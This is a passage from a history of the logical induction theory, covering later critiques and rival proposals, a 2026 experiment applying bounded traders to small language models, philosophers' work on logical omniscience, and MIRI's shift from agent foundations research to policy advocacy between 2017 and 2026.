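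### Repairs and rivals

Critch returned to the theory in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), written with David Krueger. They noted that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need for a task. Both gaps matter for safety. A logical inductor does at least as well as its efficient competitors in the long run, but someone trying to contain a system would want to know what the system can't work out by a given time.

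Others questioned the paper's definition of a logical inductor. It refers to one deductive process at a time, so someone who already knew what a process would prove could tailor prices to it without any learning. In an online discussion, one researcher said the paper was mistaken not to require a single pricing rule to succeed on every deductive process. The paper's algorithm does this, and the researcher thought the result was interesting only for that reason.

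The discussion had started from the puzzling fact that a trader can exploit the prices a logical inductor converges to if they are posted from the first day, even though the inductor's own changing prices satisfy the logical induction criterion. The same researcher described a looser criterion that allows such constant prices. According to a proof mostly due to Eisenstat, any rule that meets the looser criterion on every deductive process also meets the original one. If that is right, the choice between the two criteria hardly matters as long as one requires success on every process. But the researcher was describing the proof from memory and had not written it up.

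A sharper challenge came from two computer scientists at the University of Warwick, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024). Their paper, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of its field but raises three objections. The first is that logical induction makes no use of the words "every" and "some", so it does not relate the price of "some number has this property" to the prices of the individual cases as probability theory would. The second is that it takes a set of axioms as given, whereas they would like axioms to become trusted by making money in the market. The third is that it doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

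Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's alternative must handle statements that no finite check can settle. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it looks true in every finite range, because the largest number in the range passes the test. A market that paid out on larger and larger finite checks would therefore get it wrong forever. They turn each statement into a game. Whoever holds a share in "some number has property P" may exchange it for a share in "at least one of these numbers has P", for any finite list they choose. With "every number has P", the opponent chooses the list. The exchanges continue until only a checkable claim is left, and that claim pays out.

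The objection about "every" and "some" is partly unfair. A logical inductor does learn the links that its deductive process proves, for instance that if 3 has a property then some number has it. It can't become certain of a general law from its instances, but neither can any comparable method. The Warwick scheme's extra structure also has a drawback. It removes traders' incentive to move a price to their own probability that the statement is true, because a trader may be sure that a suitable number exists and still lose the game by failing to find it.

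In 2022 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, published "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" with Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. The paper looks for a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and some informal arguments about it, and returns a best estimate. The procedure would treat things as independent until an argument shows how they are related. For the chance that N and N + 2 are both prime, one might start from 1/(ln N)², then revise it because N + 2 is odd whenever N is. A logical inductor would arrive at good probabilities for such claims through the track records of its traders, but it would not give reasons for them. The Center wanted estimates based on arguments that people can inspect, ultimately to explain what a neural network is doing. This is also closer than logical induction to the account of informal probabilistic arguments that Yuan had hoped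 for in 2016.

### Traders against language models

Computer scientists have also adopted the idea of modeling a limited reasoner as a market. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) lists logical induction and Oesterheld and colleagues' theory alongside much older learning systems in which simple rules bid for control.

The most direct practical use so far is *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), which applies bounded traders to small language models. The paper limits how many statements a trader can bet on at once and counts only profit that is guaranteed whatever the facts are. If a model gives a claim 80 per cent when asked in one style and 20 per cent when asked in another, a trader can buy at $0.20, sell at $0.80 and keep $0.60 whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy proves that ordinary training can produce this inconsistency. If two authors in the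 training text disagree and write in different styles, a model that predicts the text perfectly will answer each style with its author's opinion, and more data won't change that.

Models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were already nearly consistent within one question format. But traders could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by exploiting inconsistencies across formats and between claims and their negations. Training a model against such a trader cut the profit from negations by a factor of about 100, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy fixed this by adding a term that rewards calibration, without reducing accuracy on the task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, near-perfect consistency came with near-total confidence on most questions, and the method did not correct factual errors.

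The collapse shows that the experiment left out a part of the 2016 criterion, the settling of bets as proofs arrive, which forces logical inductors to learn. A model that answers "50 per cent" to every claim and to its negation is perfectly consistent, so a trader who needs a guaranteed profit can't exploit it. If bets don't settle against proofs, the model needs another source of accuracy.

### Philosophers and logical omniscience

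Most of this work comes from computer scientists, mathematicians and people close to MIRI. Philosophers have been writing about logical omniscience since the 1960s, but at least three of their recent papers on it do not cite logical induction.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within reach. Standard theory makes him certain of the solution already, so he would have no reason to look. Requiring him to respect only obvious implications doesn't solve the problem, because a long enough chain of obvious steps can reach a conclusion that isn't obvious. If A obviously implies B, and B obviously implies C, then B must be at least as probable as A, and C at least as probable as B. Elga and Rayo give Watson several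 sets of probabilities, each consistent in itself, which guide him in different circumstances as his attention shifts. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, instead keep track of what a person could infer in a given number of steps.

Logical induction would not have helped them much, because they want to know what is reasonable for Watson in the next few seconds, and its guarantees hold only in the limit. If they had heard of it, that may be why they don't discuss it.

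It is harder to explain why Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) don't mention logical induction in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They prove that no computable function can assign probabilities to all the statements of arithmetic while obeying the laws of probability and giving every theorem probability 1. At best, a program can approach such a function in the limit, with no indication at any stage of how close it has come. They consider this useless for finite beings, and end by looking for a computable function that would "in some sense" learn logically. A logical inductor's limiting prices are a function of the kind they dismiss, but its daily prices are computable and improve as proofs come in, which is much of what they are asking for. They might not be satisfied with it, since nobody can tell how far any day's prices are from the limit.

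## MIRI's change of course and later verdicts on the paper, 2017–2026

### A theory that engineers were not meant to use

MIRI began moving its main effort away from agent foundations within months of publishing the paper. Agent foundations had been its chief concern since 2013, but in early 2017 it started a second programme, which needed software engineers as well as mathematicians. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote in its *2018 Update* (2018) that the programme aimed to replace gradient descent with something people could understand from the start. Gradient descent trains neural networks by adjusting huge numbers of internal values a little at a time. MIRI also continued its work on agent foundations. Soares saw the two programmes as different approaches to the same problem, and warned that people who weren't excited about logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the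 new work either.

He also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that ideas about alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) might also help people build more powerful systems. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of an idea that would be safe to publish, because it computes an upper and a lower bound for every result, which makes calculations more trustworthy but never faster. His contrasting example was probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of the methods that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea it had. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled that the group had already "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though the work contained "no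 practical engineering at all".

Another reason for privacy was that few outsiders wanted the results. "ML researchers aren't running around using logical induction", Soares wrote, adding that they weren't supposed to. He called its purpose "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 had only muddled thoughts about what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity", but a student who has learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others later worked out can think about it clearly. Similarly, a few years before 2018 nobody could write down a theory of how, even in principle, to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, but by 2018 somebody could. Soares was excited about that change, not about "any one particular algorithm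 or theorem in the paper".

If he is right about the purpose, then the fact that engineers don't use logical induction is no evidence against it. But this defence leaves its supporters with little to show a sceptic. Soares admitted that for the time being people would have to recognise the progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main claim was that its authors were less confused than before. He also apologised that his academic papers had poorly explained what he had been confused about, which may be part of why Open Philanthropy's reviewer could not see the point of "Inductive Coherence".

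### The failure of 2020

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Lack of money was not the obstacle, as Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year and MIRI did without its usual winter fundraiser.

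Soares was writing about the newer and mostly secret programme, not the research behind logical induction. The same update described Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as MIRI's two most interesting pieces of public work that year. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Demski listed "Radical Probabilism" among his own highlights, although he granted that one could see it as "merely an explanation of the older logical induction result".

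Agent foundations research continued after the programme that had displaced it ended, but it did not regain its former priority at MIRI, which supported it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. During this period, a staff member wrote online that MIRI had no plan of its own for solving alignment. The staff member said several ideas had a "tiny scrap of hope" and deserved funding, but none was promising enough for MIRI to put most of its effort into it.

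### Out of time

In January 2024 MIRI published a new strategy by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, under which policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Bourgon thought it very unlikely that alignment research would move fast enough to prevent human extinction. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was nine years until AGI. Politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the staff said they were more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop.

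One colleague disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's post. This person thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory in support of regulation.

MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the members of its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown "increasingly pessimistic" that this type of work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI praised the team's "stellar work". Its leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group that was legally part of MIRI but had its own restricted funding, but decided that parting made the most sense. Demski, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*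 (2024), wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The discussions before the decision had taken up much of his research time that year. In August he had been without a job for over a month and had not found funding.

When MIRI posted the newsletter on LessWrong, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would not sponsor the research the pause was supposed to leave time for. It's a good question, especially since Soares and Yudkowsky think people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment. Those smarter humans would presumably want whatever theory already existed. Limited time explains why MIRI's leaders stopped working on agent foundations themselves, but not why they turned down an arrangement that would have let others pay for it.

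None of these statements includes a claim that the theory was wrong. The reason MIRI gave in 2024 was lack of time, and the possible flaws Soares mentioned in 2020 were in the other programme. But the shortage of time is harder to separate from the theory's merits than MIRI's wording suggests. In 2018 Soares had written that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from "its direct applicability to deep-learning-based systems". MIRI later came to think AGI might well be only a few years off. By Soares's reasoning, a theory with a clear application to neural networks would have kept much of its value. Logical induction had no such application, so the shortage of time counted heavily against it.

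### What became of MIRI and the five authors

In May 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) set out the new objective of convincing the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that extinction was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend such research. A member of its communications staff said that MIRI's remaining research consisted of the work of a new technical governance team and some alignment research, "though much less than before". Soares and Yudkowsky made the case to the general public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

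MIRI has not disowned logical induction, but it has not kept its presentation of the result up to date. In July 2026 its website still had the original announcement, which describes the work by Garrabrant and colleagues as "a preprint of a new paper" and does not mention the 2017 conference version.

Garrabrant stayed with this kind of research longest of the five authors and seems to be the only one who still does it as his main work. Soares turned to warning the public. Jessica Taylor left MIRI in 2017 and has since written independently on philosophy and AI. Andrew Critch kept up an interest in limited reasoners for some years. In MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the staff belatedly announced his paper extending Löb's theorem to reasoners with bounded resources. The theorem is a classic result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, and Critch used his extension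 to give a condition under which programs that can read each other's source code will cooperate. By then he had also taken up existential safety more broadly in ARCHES.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had called logical induction "a large step forward" in an early comment under the name TsviBT, moved to a different subject. In later posts he describes himself as qualified to give out grants for research on making people more intelligent. He still writes about alignment, and he thinks the field never understood "reflective stability", roughly the question of whether a mind keeps its goals as it changes itself. He says people treat this as a matter of guarantees or ideal rationality, but he argues that a very capable mind has to keep changing deeply as it learns, which subjects everything in it to strong forces. If so, the self-trust theorem is of little help here, because it concerns a reasoner's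 probabilities, not its goals.

Benson-Tilsen also argues for plans that take decades. He once put the chance of AGI within about 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10 per cent, which would have left plenty of time for theory. AI progress since then has made that estimate hard to defend.

### How people judge it now

During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a forum user asked which of its past projects had been home runs. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI but was giving his own opinion, replied that the Agent Foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in the wider AI world. This seems too generous, at least for logical induction. Fairly little work builds on it, and much of that work comes from people close to MIRI. The user had also asked how MIRI could tell that a project had met its goals and that the goals were worth having,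 but Sabien offered no test.

In 2025, people who mostly admired the research debated online whether humanity could solve alignment if it had another hundred years. One participant named logical induction as real progress on logical uncertainty, along with timeless decision theory, "Embedded Agency" and some of Demski's and Garrabrant's later writing. But he doubted that ten years of this work amounted to a tenth of what was needed. He was even less impressed by the work done after the number of alignment researchers grew about a hundredfold. He thought most of them had studied what was easy to study and avoided the central problem. He guessed that even with a century to build up the field as he liked, he would have about a 25 per cent chance of success.

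Another participant was happier with the decade's progress, though he listed different advances. He thought researchers now largely understood how a mind too small to run Solomonoff's ideal method can still generalize from old data to new data. He had once considered this a major open problem about agents that are part of their world, and he credited much of the solution to older work that neither machine-learning researchers nor his own community had known about. He also listed discoveries about the inner workings of neural networks, but he did not mention logical induction. He estimated that total spending on AI safety and governance over twenty years was less than one year's budget for the physics laboratory CERN, and he would have felt good about the progress if not for the lack of time.

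The bluntest verdict came from someone who knew the team well and had just insisted that Garrabrant was a genius. He called logical induction a "genius technical insight" but thought it was worth no more to alignment than "random philosophy", and he expected most people to disagree. One person who disagreed said the research had addressed problems that people originally thought critical to alignment, so complaining now that it doesn't align an AI system was "moving the goalposts". That is a fair defence of the researchers, but it doesn't show that the result is useful for safety, because the original list of critical problems may have been wrong.

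Scott Aaronson, who had recommended the paper in 2016, later took up AI safety and spent a year at OpenAI. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he said that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need something outside themselves to show when an idea is wrong. His examples were quantum computing, which had a theory for decades before it had interesting experiments, and deep learning, which has vast amounts of data and almost no theory. He thought alignment had long had neither, and much of what he saw at MIRI looked to him like philosophy done from first principles, almost a form of theology. He had joined the field because systems such as GPT made it possible to test which safety measures work.

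Aaronson was talking about alignment as a whole, so this is not a change of mind about the paper. He advised a field with neither theory nor data to break off small pieces of the problem that do have a mathematical theory. Logical induction seems a good example, since mathematicians can check its proofs. But it is a theory of reasoning and doesn't provide a way to check claims about an AI system's safety.

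Others object that machine learning never needed a theory like this. One sceptic pointed out that engineers built neural networks without using Solomonoff's theory of induction, and expected them to have just as little use for logical induction. The sceptic also compared abstract decision theories that ignore how much computation they require to vehicle designs that ignore drag. The comparison is partly unfair to logical induction, whose whole subject is reasoning with limited computing time. But its criterion disregards any finite delay, however long, and engineers have to care how long a computation takes. So far the sceptic's prediction has held up. No leading AI company seems to have reported using logical induction in a model or a safety test, and the nearest thing to an application is still Dragonevskiy's experiment with small language models.

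Researchers who like the theory also concede that it is infeasible. One of them wanted to model how people quite easily estimate the chance that a mathematical statement is true. He thought logical induction at least gives an idea of what doing this well would mean. But he added that "there is still something left to understand", since people can't be running anything so slow.

A newer researcher, working in a training programme for alignment, has proposed two projects that build on logical induction but has also called it "total overkill". His example is the nth binary digit of a number like π. He thinks a sensible reasoner would notice that the digits look random and give each one a probability of 50 per cent until it had computed it. A logical inductor must, in the limit, give the right digit by day n. This requirement is less absurd than he suggests, because a program can compute the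 nth digit in time polynomial in n, so an efficient trader can work it out and bet on it. (The digits in the 2016 paper's own example are too far out for a trader to do this.) But he is right that such a strong guarantee takes a lot of computation, since the algorithm has to run even the most unpromising traders.

One of his projects starts from Garrabrant's example of the agent that takes $5 forever when it could have $10. The order in which the algorithm lists its traders determines which traders are rich early on, and so which habits the agent falls into. He suggests treating such a habit as a preference for the $5. That would give agents something like a character without anyone adding goals by hand. But Garrabrant's agent is trying to get as much money as it can, and if every lasting habit counts as a preference, it becomes hard to say that an agent has made a mistake.

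He has also considered how to make the theory less demanding. One could require protection only against traders with short programs, and list the simplest first. The prices might then reflect only patterns with a simple description. He hasn't yet found a version he considers principled.
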